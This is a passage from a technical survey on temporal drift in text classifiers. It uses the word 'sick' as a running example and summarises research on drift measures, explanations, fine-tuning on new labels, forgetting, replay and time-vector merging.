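The best method compared the word's two contextual embeddings and scored a macro F1 of 70.3, where random guessing would score 50. The best model fine-tuned on the pairs scored 60.6. "Bullpen" kept its meaning in 91% of its pairs, but the embedding method was right on only 38% of them, so it must have mistaken many new contexts for new meanings. People also found the task hard, with agreement of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was especially low for words such as "virus" and "mask", where a new situation is difficult to separate from a new sense.

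An operator who already suspects that a particular word's usage has changed can instead track how often people use it in its slang sense. *The SlangTrack Dataset*, a paper by Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues in the proceedings of *The 6th International Workshop on Computational Approaches to Language Change* (2026), provides 12,712 labelled uses of ten words that have both slang and standard senses. One of the words is "salty", which can mean resentful as slang. The slang sense made up a minority of uses in a corpus of American English from 1980 to 2010 but more than 70% in tweets from 2010 to 2020. Some of that difference probably reflects Twitter's more informal style.

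A version of BERT given added sentiment and emotion information had an F1 of 72% on slang uses and 92% on standard ones. GPT-4o, given no examples, recognised 82% of slang uses but also labelled 21% of standard uses as slang. These error rates are too high for judging a single text reliably, but low enough to reveal a large trend. If the true share of slang uses rose from 6% to 72%, the share GPT-4o labelled as slang would rise from about 25% to 65%. An operator could also calculate the true shares by measuring both error rates on a sample of labelled uses, provided that the rates stayed the same over time, which they may not. The error rates also differ between words.

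### Does measured drift predict errors?

A detector can be right that language has changed and still say little about whether the classifier is making more mistakes. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, by Chang, Halder and colleagues, tested this link directly. They measured how far each new text was from the training data in three ways:

- **Vocabulary drift** is high when the text's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) are rare in the training data. It is the average of −log P(w), where P(w) is a word's frequency there.
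- **Structural drift** is the same kind of average for grammar. It is high when each word's part of speech is hard to predict from the previous four.
- **Semantic drift** is the average distance between the contextual embeddings of the text's content words and those of the same words in the training data. This is the APD with a single text as the second period.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews from one year and used labelled reviews from the same year to learn how the three measures related to its errors. They then predicted which reviews from later years the model would get right.

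They scored the predictions by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen review the classifier labelled correctly received a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen review it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three correctly labelled reviews have predicted chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrongly labelled ones have 0.7 and 0.3, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

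The last column of the table shows the error in predicting RoBERTa's overall accuracy in later years, as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy would not change.

| Measure | AUC on later reviews | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary drift | 0.571 | 106% |
| Structural drift | 0.581 | 146% |
| Semantic drift | 0.586 | 110% |
| All three together | 0.596 | 85% |
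| Distance between fine-tuned embeddings | 0.834 | 237% |

The three measures together are only slightly better than guessing at picking out errors. Embeddings of whole reviews from the fine-tuned RoBERTa itself (last row) rank reviews far better. Their estimate of overall accuracy is the worst in the table, but the percentages exaggerate the problem. RoBERTa's accuracy was on average only 0.20 percentage points lower in later years. Assuming no change was wrong by about 0.6 points, while the fine-tuned distance was wrong by about 1.4 points. An error of 1.4 points would be tolerable in a rough estimate but is too large for detecting a fall of 0.20 points.

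The high AUC also doesn't show that the fine-tuned distance detects drift, because the AUC was slightly higher, at 0.852, on reviews from the same year as the training data than on later ones. The distance seems mainly to find reviews that are difficult in any year, such as lukewarm ones. Sending the most distant reviews to a person could still be worthwhile, but they might not include a review that uses "sick" as praise. If fine-tuning has moved "sick" close to the language of complaints, as it did with "movie", that review would look like a familiar complaint.

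Chang and colleagues state that they measured changes in the input distribution, P(x), and left concept drift to future work. Amazon reviews are also a hard test of the measures, because there was hardly any loss in performance to predict. The measures might work better on tweets about vaccines, where classifiers deteriorated much faster.

### Can explanations still show which words a model relies on?

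An operator who suspects that a word's usage has changed can use attribution methods to check whether the classifier's decisions depend on that word. These methods score each word in a text by its contribution to the prediction. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) tested whether the scores remain trustworthy on text newer than the training data. They fine-tuned BERT on six datasets, including news, fact-checks and reviews, and applied eight attribution methods to texts from the training period and two later periods.

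The researchers tested each explanation in two ways. If the highest-scoring words matter, removing them should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve that confidence. The researchers compared both effects with the effects of choosing words at random.

Scaled attention performed best among the explanation methods tested. It multiplies a word's attention weight by how strongly the prediction responds to that weight. On Yelp reviews, it scored more than twice as high as random choice in every period. LIME and GradientSHAP, two widely used methods, generally did no better than random choice. The scores did not consistently fall when BERT's accuracy did, so a model can become less accurate without its explanations getting worse.

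Zhao and colleagues have doubts about the second test. DeepLift, another attribution method, often scored worse than random choice on it. But when Zhao and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the words each method had selected, DeepLift's words worked better than those of a method that had scored higher on the test. The results for scaled attention are more convincing because scaled attention also did well when classifiers were retrained this way.

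Explanations of a classifier's labels can help an operator decide which words to check, but they can't show that a word's usage has changed. A faithful explanation of "This board is sick" shows only that "sick" produced the negative label, which was also true when that label was correct. An operator can take the words whose embeddings have moved most, use scaled attention to find which of them often decide the classifier's label, and have people label about 20 recent texts containing each one.

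## Does fine-tuning on new examples restore performance?

Fine-tuning on labelled examples from the new period usually recovers far more of the lost accuracy than continued pretraining on new, unlabelled text, but it doesn't always restore a classifier's original score. Most of the experiments involve changes in topics, people and labelling rules, so they provide less evidence about words that change their meaning.

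### What a new example changes

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and adjusts them after each labelled example or small batch. If p is the probability the model gives to a positive label, the loss is −ln p for a positive review and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. For example, a classifier that adds up word weights might still have a weight of −2.20 for "sick". A developer fine-tunes it on "This board is sick" with a positive label. If the other words add nothing, p is 0.10 and the loss is 2.30. If p were 0.90, the loss would be 0.11.

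The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. For the weight of a word that occurs once in the review, it is p − y, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The training procedure moves the weight a small step against the gradient:

w(new) = w(old) − η(p − y)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.1, this example moves the weight of "sick" from −2.20 to −2.11, which isn't enough to change any label. If 70% of new reviews with "sick" are positive, as in the earlier example, the weight passes zero after about 56 such reviews and settles near +0.85. Since "sick" occurs in only 0.5% of reviews, a random sample would need about 11,000 reviews to include 56 with the word. Training can go over the same reviews several times, so fewer are needed. A developer who suspects that "sick" has changed meaning can also search for reviews that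 contain it and label only those.

A transformer represents the whole text as a list of numbers h and computes a score from it, z = u·h + b, where u and b are weights of the final layer. If p is the predicted probability of a positive label and y is the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the gradient for u is (p − y)h, so training on a positive example makes similar texts score higher. The gradient for h is (p − y)u. Backpropagation, which calculates gradients layer by layer from the output to the input, uses this gradient to adjust the earlier weights, moving h towards representations that the model already classifies as positive. One labelled review therefore changes both how the model represents "sick" and how it turns representations into labels. The older sense of the word shares many of these weights, so the model may become less accurate on it.

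Continued pretraining uses the same kind of step with a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a hidden or upcoming word. From many sentences like "That trick was sick, it was amazing", a model can learn that "sick" occurs among words of praise. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on old reviews in which "amazing" is positive, the classifier may treat the new sense of "sick" as positive too. But the old reviews that contain "sick" are mostly complaints, so training on them also moves the classifier back toward treating the word as negative.

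### New labels compared with new text

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, by Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of the two methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on eight tasks. For each task, they kept the test texts fixed and varied the period the training labels came from, using about the same number from each.

Luu and colleagues summarised the results as a rate of loss, in points per year. Suppose a model trained on labels from the test year scores 80, models trained on labels one and two years older score 72 and 64, and a model trained on labels one year newer scores 72. The losses are 16, 8, 0 and 8 points, from the oldest training year to the newest. Luu and colleagues gave the losses of the older models a minus sign (−16, −8, 0, 8) and fitted a straight line, whose slope here is 8 points per year. They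 then averaged the slopes over all test periods. The average was 7.72 points a year for guessing the party of the politician who wrote a tweet and 5.46 for guessing which of three news organisations published an article. It was below one point for four of the eight tasks, and lowest for predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, at 0.26.

The table gives scores on the newest test period. Before fine-tuning, the "older text" models had continued pretraining on unlabelled text from the first period, and the "newer text" models on unlabelled text from the last. Scores are macro F1 out of 100, except for summaries, where Rouge-L measures the overlap with a human-written summary.

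| Task, old and new period | Old labels | Old labels, older text | Old labels, newer text | New labels | New labels, newer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a tweet's author, 2015 and 2020 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| Type of name in a tweet, 2014 and 2019 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Type of scientific term, 1980–1999 and 2010–2016 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
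| Conference of an AI paper, 2009–2011 and 2018–2020 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 79.4 |
| Framing of a news story, 2009–2010 and 2015–2016 | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 41.9 |
| Publisher of a news story, same periods | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| Summary of a news story, same periods | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Stars of a Yelp review, 2013 and 2019 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

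On six of the eight tasks, fine-tuning on new labels helped more than continued pretraining on newer text. When continued pretraining did help, the age of the text often mattered little. For scientific terms, older text raised the score by 9.2 points and newer text by 9.6, so most of the gain came from training on more scientific text.

The two exceptions are AI papers and Yelp reviews. On AI papers, models trained on newer text and old labels scored slightly higher than models trained on new labels. Adding the same text to the new labels lowered the score by 5.6 points, so the results for this task look erratic. On Yelp reviews, new labels brought no improvement, but more review text helped even when it was old. Yelp is the only sentiment task of the eight, and its results give no reason to expect frequent relabelling of ordinary restaurant reviews to help.

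### Why the party result is not about word meaning

The party task shows the second-largest benefit from new labels, after the publisher task, but no word needs to have changed its meaning to explain this. A politician who attacked the president on Twitter was probably a Republican in 2015, when Barack Obama was president, but probably a Democrat by 2020, when Donald Trump was president. An election caused this concept drift, and the meaning of "president" stayed the same.

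The proportions of the labels also changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate the causes, but a rough calculation suggests that the change in proportions played a minor part. If the evidence in each party's tweets followed a normal distribution, a classifier that was up to date in every other respect but expected the 2015 proportions would score about 72 instead of 78. The old model scored 48.4, about the same as random guessing, so it must have lost nearly all its ability to tell the parties apart.

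New labels did not restore the original performance either. The 2015 model scored 91.4 on 2015 tweets, 13 points more than the 2020 model scored on 2020 tweets. Continued pretraining on 2020 text closed only 0.3 points of that gap, so the later tweets were probably harder to classify.

### Why newer text can improve prediction without improving classification

*Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that recent text may add little. The study used 36 months of Reddit comments, from March 2017 to February 2020. The unlabelled comments came from two news forums and the labelled ones from five political forums. The task was to identify which political forum a comment came from. Each forum contributed equally in every month, which rules out label shift.

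Some versions of BERT were pretrained further on a million news comments from a single month, and others on a million from all 36 months. This comparison separates the benefit of recent text from the benefit of Reddit text in general. The table gives macro F1, averaged over all test months, after fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled comments. Guessing would score 20.

| Continued pretraining | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
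|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| News comments from all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| News comments from the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Labels from the test month added about two points in every row. Text from the test month added almost nothing beyond text from all months, although it made BERT about 1% better at predicting hidden words in that month's political comments.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert traced this mismatch to individual words. Proper nouns made up less than 5% of the hidden tokens but accounted for 37% of the improvement in prediction. Many came from news events, such as "Kavanaugh" in October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. BERT splits the name into pieces, the last of which, "ugh", occurred in names in 67 of that month's 5,000 test comments, across all five forums. Learning the name therefore helps a model predict it but not identify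 which forum a comment is from. About two-thirds of the most improved word pieces occurred in more than one forum. Those that occurred in only one appeared in an average of 1.28 comments each, too few to help.

The forums did differ in their users' attitudes to the news. When Trump dismissed his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, in March 2018, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for Tillerson and a user of another insulted him. BERT could learn who Tillerson was from comments on general news forums, but not which forum's users disliked him.

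This explanation suggests that the result may not carry over to "sick", because a change of polarity always affects a sentiment label, whereas a name can become common without favouring any label. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect newer text to help more when the changes are specific to one class or build up over decades. Su and colleagues' results support this expectation only weakly, since extra training on changed words produced small gains.

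### Can fine-tuning make up for old pretraining?

A model fine-tuned on newly labelled examples may still have outdated knowledge from its pretraining. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa further on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million new ones. Without updates, a model's ability to predict hidden words in new tweets worsened by almost 10% in a year.

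The model learned new uses of familiar words from the updates. Given "I keep forgetting to bring a ___", the version from early 2020 suggested "bag", "purse" and "charger". The next version suggested "mask" first. Only the version from the last quarter of 2021 completed "Looking forward to watching ___ Game tonight!" with "Squid", after the television series.

Loureiro and colleagues also checked whether the updates helped only because they added more text. They doubled the number of tweets from the third quarter of 2021 in one model's training data and added the same number from the fourth quarter to another's. On fourth-quarter tweets, the extra older tweets gave only about 30% of the improvement that the newer ones did. Recency therefore explains most of the gain in word prediction. The study's labelled tests used tweets from 2018 or earlier, so they don't show whether a classifier of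 new tweets needs the updates.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained four models with 1.5 billion weights each on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. For five of the tasks above, they fine-tuned every model on labels from each available period and tested it on all periods. A model could therefore have old pretraining and new labels, or the reverse. The table gives the rate of loss as before, in points per year of gap.

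| Task | Old labels | Old pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news story | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| Summary of a news story | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| Party of a tweet's author | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 |

Longpre and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not overcome outdated pretraining, but their measurements agree with those of Luu and colleagues, who advise preferring new labels. Labels five years out of date lower scores by about 14 points on average, while pretraining text five years out of date lowers them by about 2. New labels remove the larger loss and leave most of the smaller one. On the party task, the expected loss from five-year-old pretraining is 1.4 points, of the same order as the 0.3 and 2.4 points that Luu and colleagues gained from newer text.

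The smaller loss, from old pretraining text, might matter more for larger models. In models with only 20 million weights, it was 0.08 points a year, which chance could explain. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models can't use subtle signs of a text's period. But two model sizes are too few to predict the loss for the much larger models of 2026.

### Adapting without new labels

Because labels from people are expensive, researchers have looked for substitutes. One is self-labelling, in which the old model labels new texts and a model then trains on those labels. Agarwal and Nenkova found that this consistently improved results on their four tasks. For finding names in tweets, it worked better than new labels from people.

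Self-labelling would probably fail when a word changes polarity. The old classifier labels "This board is sick" negative with high confidence, so training on its own labels would strengthen the outdated association. The method works when the old model is right about most new texts and can learn unfamiliar words from the familiar ones around them. It might therefore learn the new meaning of "sick" from long reviews full of other praise, but not from short posts.

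The evidence is also less favourable on other tasks. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) tested self-labelling on hospital notes, European Union laws and computer science abstracts. Self-labelling lowered macro F1 by 4.7 points on the laws and left it almost unchanged on the notes and abstracts.

Their own method works as follows:

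1. Select new documents that seem unfamiliar, because the old model is unsure of them, their embeddings lie far from the old ones, or they use rare technical terms.
2. For each, find the three most similar documents in the old labelled data.
3. Replace technical terms in those old documents with synonyms from specialist dictionaries or, for the laws and abstracts, also from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.
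4. Train the old model on the altered documents, keeping their old labels.

| Macro F1 on the new period | Hospital notes | EU laws | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the old period | 40.7 | 46.8 | 34.9 |
| Old model adapted without new labels | 52.1 | 56.2 | 49.8 |
| Model trained on the new period | 65.8 | 71.7 | 65.5 |

The method closed between 38% and 49% of the gap, a large share for a method that needs no new labels. But Liu and colleagues designed it for new terms that express old concepts. If doctors start using a different name for a disease, the new name is a synonym for the old one, so the old label carries over. "Sick" is the reverse case, an old word with a new meaning, so its old label is now wrong.

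### How many new labels are enough?

The Reddit experiment shows how the score grows with the number of labels. The labels and unlabelled news comments in this table come from all 36 months, so the table measures only the effect of having more labels.

| Labelled comments | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No continued pretraining | 34.2 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 49.4 |
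| Ten million news comments | 38.7 | 42.4 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 50.1 |

Doubling the number of labels added one or two points each time, with no clear limit. Unlabelled text was most useful when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, adding ten million unlabelled news comments raised the score almost as much as 4,000 more labels would have. With 320,000 labels, the same comments added less than a point.

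BERT scored higher with 20,000 labels from the test month (45.4) than with 40,000 labels spread over the three years (44.7). A company with a limited budget may therefore do better to label a modest number of current texts than to keep adding to an old collection.

Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling*, tried to reduce the number further. They worked at Amazon on a classifier that decides whether a product is an exact match for a customer's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Amazon had changed its definitions of these classes. For example, trousers for ages 3–4 used to be irrelevant to a search for clothes for a two-year-old, but became a substitute. The correct labels had changed even though the words meant the same as before.

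The researchers turned each relabelled example into several yes-or-no entailment questions, which ask whether one text follows from another. If the old label was "irrelevant", the model received the search, the product and the statement "changed from irrelevant to substitute match", and had to say whether the statement was true. It received similar statements for "exact" and "complement", and "remained irrelevant match" for no change. For a new product, the old classifier supplies the old label, and the answer is the label given by the statement the model rates most probable. The model therefore only has to learn how the rules changed and can keep using what it knew about products.

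The table gives macro F1 under the new definitions. The old classifier, without any update, scored 35.5.

| New labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entailment-style method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 27.2 | 34.7 |
| 1,000 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| All, about 44,000 | 41.9 | 44.0 |

With 10 or 100 new labels, both methods did worse than the old classifier left unchanged. On this task, updating began to outperform it only at around 1,000 labels. Roychowdhury and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the old classifier had learned from millions of examples. It is still the relevant comparison for an operator, who can always leave the classifier alone.

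The method seems to work because it includes the old label. A version that included only the new label scored 28.1 with 100 labels, little better than ordinary fine-tuning. In Amazon's live system, which used a larger model, the new definitions had lowered the old classifier's score by 8.1 points. After people relabelled a quarter of the data, ordinary fine-tuning still left the classifier 4.0 points below its earlier score, while the entailment-style method brought it to 1.6 points above. The entailment-style method is slower, because the model has to evaluate one statement per class.

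A developer could use similar statements for a sentiment classifier, such as "changed from negative to positive" for a review containing "sick". The method suits such words because the classifier's errors on them are systematic, but Amazon's experiment doesn't test this use.

The new labels must also be mostly correct. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested this on a different task, checking whether a stored answer fits a new question. On all three datasets, fine-tuning helped as long as fewer than about 30% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the model learned the wrong association and performed worse than without fine-tuning. Annotators who don't know the new slang could easily exceed this limit on the word whose meaning changed. If an annotator labels every review containing "sick" as negative when 70% of them are now positive, 70% of those labels are wrong, even if every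 other label in the sample is correct.

### How close do experiments come to a reversed word?

Gosai and colleagues recommend handling words such as "sick" and "fire" with continual learning, which means updating the model's weights regularly as language changes. More recent fine-tuning experiments mostly test related problems.

Several of these studies teach a model something new instead of correcting what it already learned. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a method that adds an invented word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The original weights stay frozen, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared this method with LoRA, a common form of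 fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. With the same data and training settings, the invented words steered the model's answers better. Settings that suit a single word may not suit LoRA, so the comparison may favor the invented words.

This approach doesn't transfer easily to words that gain a new sense. "Sick" is spelled the same whether it means ill or is used as praise. To give the new sense its own vocabulary entry, a developer would first have to decide which sense each writer meant, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

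*Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) is more relevant because it covers new senses of words in Finnish, Russian and German. Its fine-tuned open models defined these senses better than the best entries in a 2024 competition, which used closed commercial models. This suggests that fine-tuning can help a model describe an unfamiliar sense from examples of its use. But a model that can define "sick" as "excellent" may still rely on the old association when it labels a review. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) could help test this because it separates six senses of "salty", including "irritated" and an approving one for something old and well used. A researcher could fine-tune a classifier on recent texts and compare its accuracy on each sense.

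The closest of these experiments to a reversal is artificial. Roychowdhury and colleagues labeled news articles on four topics for an imagined reader who found world and business news relevant, and sport and technology irrelevant. They then reversed the labels of every topic except business. A classifier trained on the old labels scored 22.9 on the new ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning with 100 new labels raised the score to 42.7. If the four topics are equally common, that is almost exactly the score for calling every article relevant, so the model had apparently learned only that "relevant" was now the more frequent label. With 1,000 labels it scored 88.3, so it had learned which topics had changed. Fewer labels might be enough with other training settings, because the run with 100 labels had only about 60 very small training steps.

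The entailment-style method scored 73.1 with just ten labels, but it was also given each article's true old label, and reversing every old label would score 73.3. The method seems to have learned from the ten examples to reverse every label, including those for business news, which should have stayed the same.

Fine-tuning can therefore overturn a strongly learned association, given enough correct labels. "Sick" would be harder in one respect, because only some of its uses have become praise, and the model would also have to learn to use the rest of the sentence to tell which ones. The sports articles all changed their label together, and nearly all of them share a vocabulary that identifies them.

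## What does fine-tuning cost, and can a model keep the old usage as well?

A classifier fine-tuned to read "sick" as praise may stop recognising it as a complaint. Training on old and new examples together usually limits this loss, but no mixture of examples can teach a model to give "This board is sick" two labels. Fine-tuning also requires new labels and new tests, and it can make chatbots refuse fewer harmful requests.

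### Why new training can erase old associations

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training reduces errors only on the examples it uses. If a developer fine-tunes on reviews of concerts and skateboards, the loss doesn't include errors on reviews of spoiled food. The two senses of "sick" share most of the model's weights, so the updates that teach the model to read the word as praise can also change the label it gives to "The oysters made me sick".

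Some changed labels are improvements. A classifier for current reviews should switch its label for "This board is sick", but it should still label the sentence about oysters a complaint. Many people still use the old sense, and a historian sorting old texts needs a model that recognizes it. In *Chronoberg*, Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2025) report that both modern hate-speech checks they tried flagged a sentence from an early twentieth-century book containing the words "if you get gay", which used an older sense unrelated to sexuality.

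A low score on old text doesn't prove forgetting, because the model may never have learned the old usage. In the party task of Luu and colleagues, the model trained on 2020 labels scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, while the model trained on 2015 labels scored 91.4, but the 2020 model had never seen labels from 2015. To observe forgetting, researchers have to train one model on several periods in order. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, did this for the party task, fine-tuning a small version of T5 month by month. Its score on each year's tweets peaked when training reached the end of that year, then gradually fell. When they trained the same model to predict news text, it kept improving on every year. This is probably because later political tweets contradict earlier ones (an attack on the president suggests a different party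 once the president's party changes), while later news mostly adds to earlier news.

Hegde and colleagues studied a much longer time span. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion weights on English books in five steps, from 1750–1799 to 1950–2000, then tested it again on text from the first period. Its perplexity had risen by 13% on sentences whose words had kept their positive or negative associations, and 34% on sentences with words whose associations had shifted.

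They also tried elastic weight consolidation, a standard method against forgetting, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new text:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters for the old text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method cut the rise on stable words from 13% to 6% but helped much less with shifting words. If the old and new uses of a word depend on the same weights, protecting those weights also makes the new use harder to learn.

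The gap between 13% and 34% may exaggerate the effect of changed meaning. The researchers estimated a word's associations in each period by averaging modern ratings of the words used most similarly to it then. By this measure, "febrile" became positive after 1950. Many of the shifting words, such as "bewitchments", are also rare, and a model may forget rare words faster regardless of any change in meaning.

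### How many new examples outweigh the old ones?

Suppose a company's old training data contain 1,000 reviews with "sick", of which 900 are negative and 100 positive. New reviews with the word are 70% positive. If the developer pools n new ones with the old, the positive reviews are in the majority only when

100 + 0.7n > 900 + 0.3n, which means n > 2,000.

Since "sick" occurs in 0.5% of reviews, the developer would need labels for about 400,000 new reviews. Training only on the new reviews reverses the association at once. But the model then also estimates that 70% of old reviews with "sick" are positive, when the true figure is 10%.

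The developer can also give old reviews less weight. If a review's weight halves with every year of age, a three-year-old review counts one eighth as much as a new one, and 250 new uses are enough to balance the old ones. The table shows the estimated share of reviews containing "sick" that are positive.

| New uses | Old and new counted equally | Old uses counted as 1/8 | New uses only |
|---|---|---|---|
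| 100 | 15% | 37% | 70% |
| 250 | 22% | 50% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 69% | 70% |

The simplest policy is to train on a recent window of labels, such as the last twelve months, and discard the rest. This works well when labels are plentiful. But a window of 2,000 labelled reviews would contain only about ten with "sick", and there is a 15% chance that the positive ones would not outnumber the negative ones. A short window can also discard examples that will soon be useful again. Nylund and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 58 months of news and found that models tended to do relatively well on news from the same calendar month in other years.

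With replay, the developer mixes a sample of old examples into the new fine-tuning data, so errors on the old examples still add to the loss. In this example, the developer can add up to 500 old uses to 1,000 new ones before the majority becomes negative. Replay also protects what the model has learned about every other word in the old reviews.

These counts matter most for texts without helpful context. Where the context shows which sense is meant, a transformer can learn both uses from mixed data. For "This board is sick", the old and new examples have opposite labels, and the model can only learn the more frequent one. A company that classifies only current reviews can therefore train on a window of recent examples if it has many labels, or weight examples by age if it has few. If it also needs to classify old texts, it should replay old examples and give the model some indication of which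 period each text comes from.

### Does one model for all periods work?

Training on a decade of text at once can work well. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022, and had people label them as hateful or not. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on all ten years together and on single years. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 without any training examples and a version of Llama 3 trained on another dataset, which covers 2020 to early 2023. The table shows their average yearly F1 scores for the first three years and for the last three.

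| Model | 2013–2015 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, trained on all ten years | 69.4 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3, trained on 2020–2023 | 60.1 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3, trained only on the year of the test | 49.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5, no training examples | 55.6 | 80.9 |

The model trained on recent tweets scored 27 points lower on the early years than on the late ones. Most of that drop is probably because the early tweets were harder, since the model trained on all years also dropped 16 points and GPT-5 dropped 25. On the early years, the recent model scored nine points below the all-years model, which is a better estimate of how much it lost by not training on old tweets. On the late years, it scored only about one point higher, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 test tweets per year. Including old tweets therefore seems to have done little to lower the all-years model's score on new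 ones.

The poor results of the single-year models are weaker evidence about the effect of time, because each was trained on about 800 tweets, compared with 8,000 for the all-years model. The extra examples may explain the whole difference. When Röttger and Pierrehumbert kept the number of labels equal, models trained on labels from the test month scored about two points higher than models trained on labels from all months. Developers should therefore usually keep any old labels they have, but spend money for new labels on current texts.

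None of these experiments tests a word whose usage has reversed. Training on a decade of tweets can improve a classifier's average score even if the majority label for "sick" is still the old one, which is now wrong. The same is true of the pooled counts until there are 2,000 new uses.

### Adding and subtracting periods

Instead of training one model on everything, a developer could train one per period and combine their weights. Nylund and colleagues call the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights a time vector:

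τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the pretrained weights and θ_t for the weights after fine-tuning on period t. To approximate a time between periods j and k, they mix two vectors and add the result to the pretrained weights:

θ = θ_pre + ατ_j + (1 − α)τ_k

They tried this on the party task with a three-billion-weight version of T5. On tweets from 2016 to 2019, the 2015 model had an average macro F1 of 0.689 and the 2020 model 0.697. The equal mixture scored 0.777, and models trained on each year's own labels scored 0.834. The mixture closed more than half of the gap without any labels from those four years. On news summaries, it barely improved on the better of the two original models.

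Mixing approximates usage in the years in between but does not preserve both the old usage and the new. In the naive Bayes example, the old weight for "sick" was −2.20 and the new one +0.85. Their average, −0.68, would be correct when about 34% of reviews with the word were positive, but it is wrong for both the old and new reviews.

In experiments with more than two periods, merged models also usually did worse than a single model trained on all the data. Nylund and colleagues averaged the time vectors of all six years of political tweets, using a small T5. Tested on every year, the result scored 0.608, below the best single-year model (0.710) and far below a model trained on all years at once (0.785). *Towards Robust Sentiment Analysis of Temporally-Sensitive Policy-Related Online Text* (Alba, Warner and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of merging period models on tweets about climate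 change, tweets about Covid-19 vaccines and newspaper articles about AI. Across four types of model and three datasets, a single model trained on all periods did best in eleven of twelve cases. In the other case, the best merged model led by 0.89 points. Some merged models came within a few points, so merging may still suit a company that wants to add a new period without retraining on all its old data.

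Time vectors can also carry a classifier into a period that has no labels:

τ_k ≈ α₁τ_j + (α₂τ_k^LM − α₃τ_j^LM)

The terms marked LM come from models trained only to predict text, so the bracket represents how language changed between periods j and k. Adding it to the 2015 party classifier improved its scores on later tweets, especially in the larger models. However, Nylund and colleagues reported the result from the best of more than 300 combinations of α₁, α₂ and α₃. Changing α₁ alone, which adds no information about the new period, also helped. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the classifier improved because of information in the newer text.

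In another experiment, they replaced some of the weights in the small T5 trained on 2015 tweets with those of the 2020 model. Replacing the input embeddings, the starting list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, left its score on 2020 tweets unchanged at 0.590. Replacing all the other weights instead raised the score to 0.799, almost exactly that of the full 2020 model. Ordinary fine-tuning stores the change mostly in weights that all words share, so a developer can't update "sick" by copying the new model's entry for that word.

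### Telling the model the date

If the input includes a date, one model can label the same sentence differently for different dates. "2015: This board is sick" and "2026: This board is sick" are different inputs, so the old and new examples no longer contradict each other. The model estimates P(y|x,t) instead of P(y|x), where t is the date.

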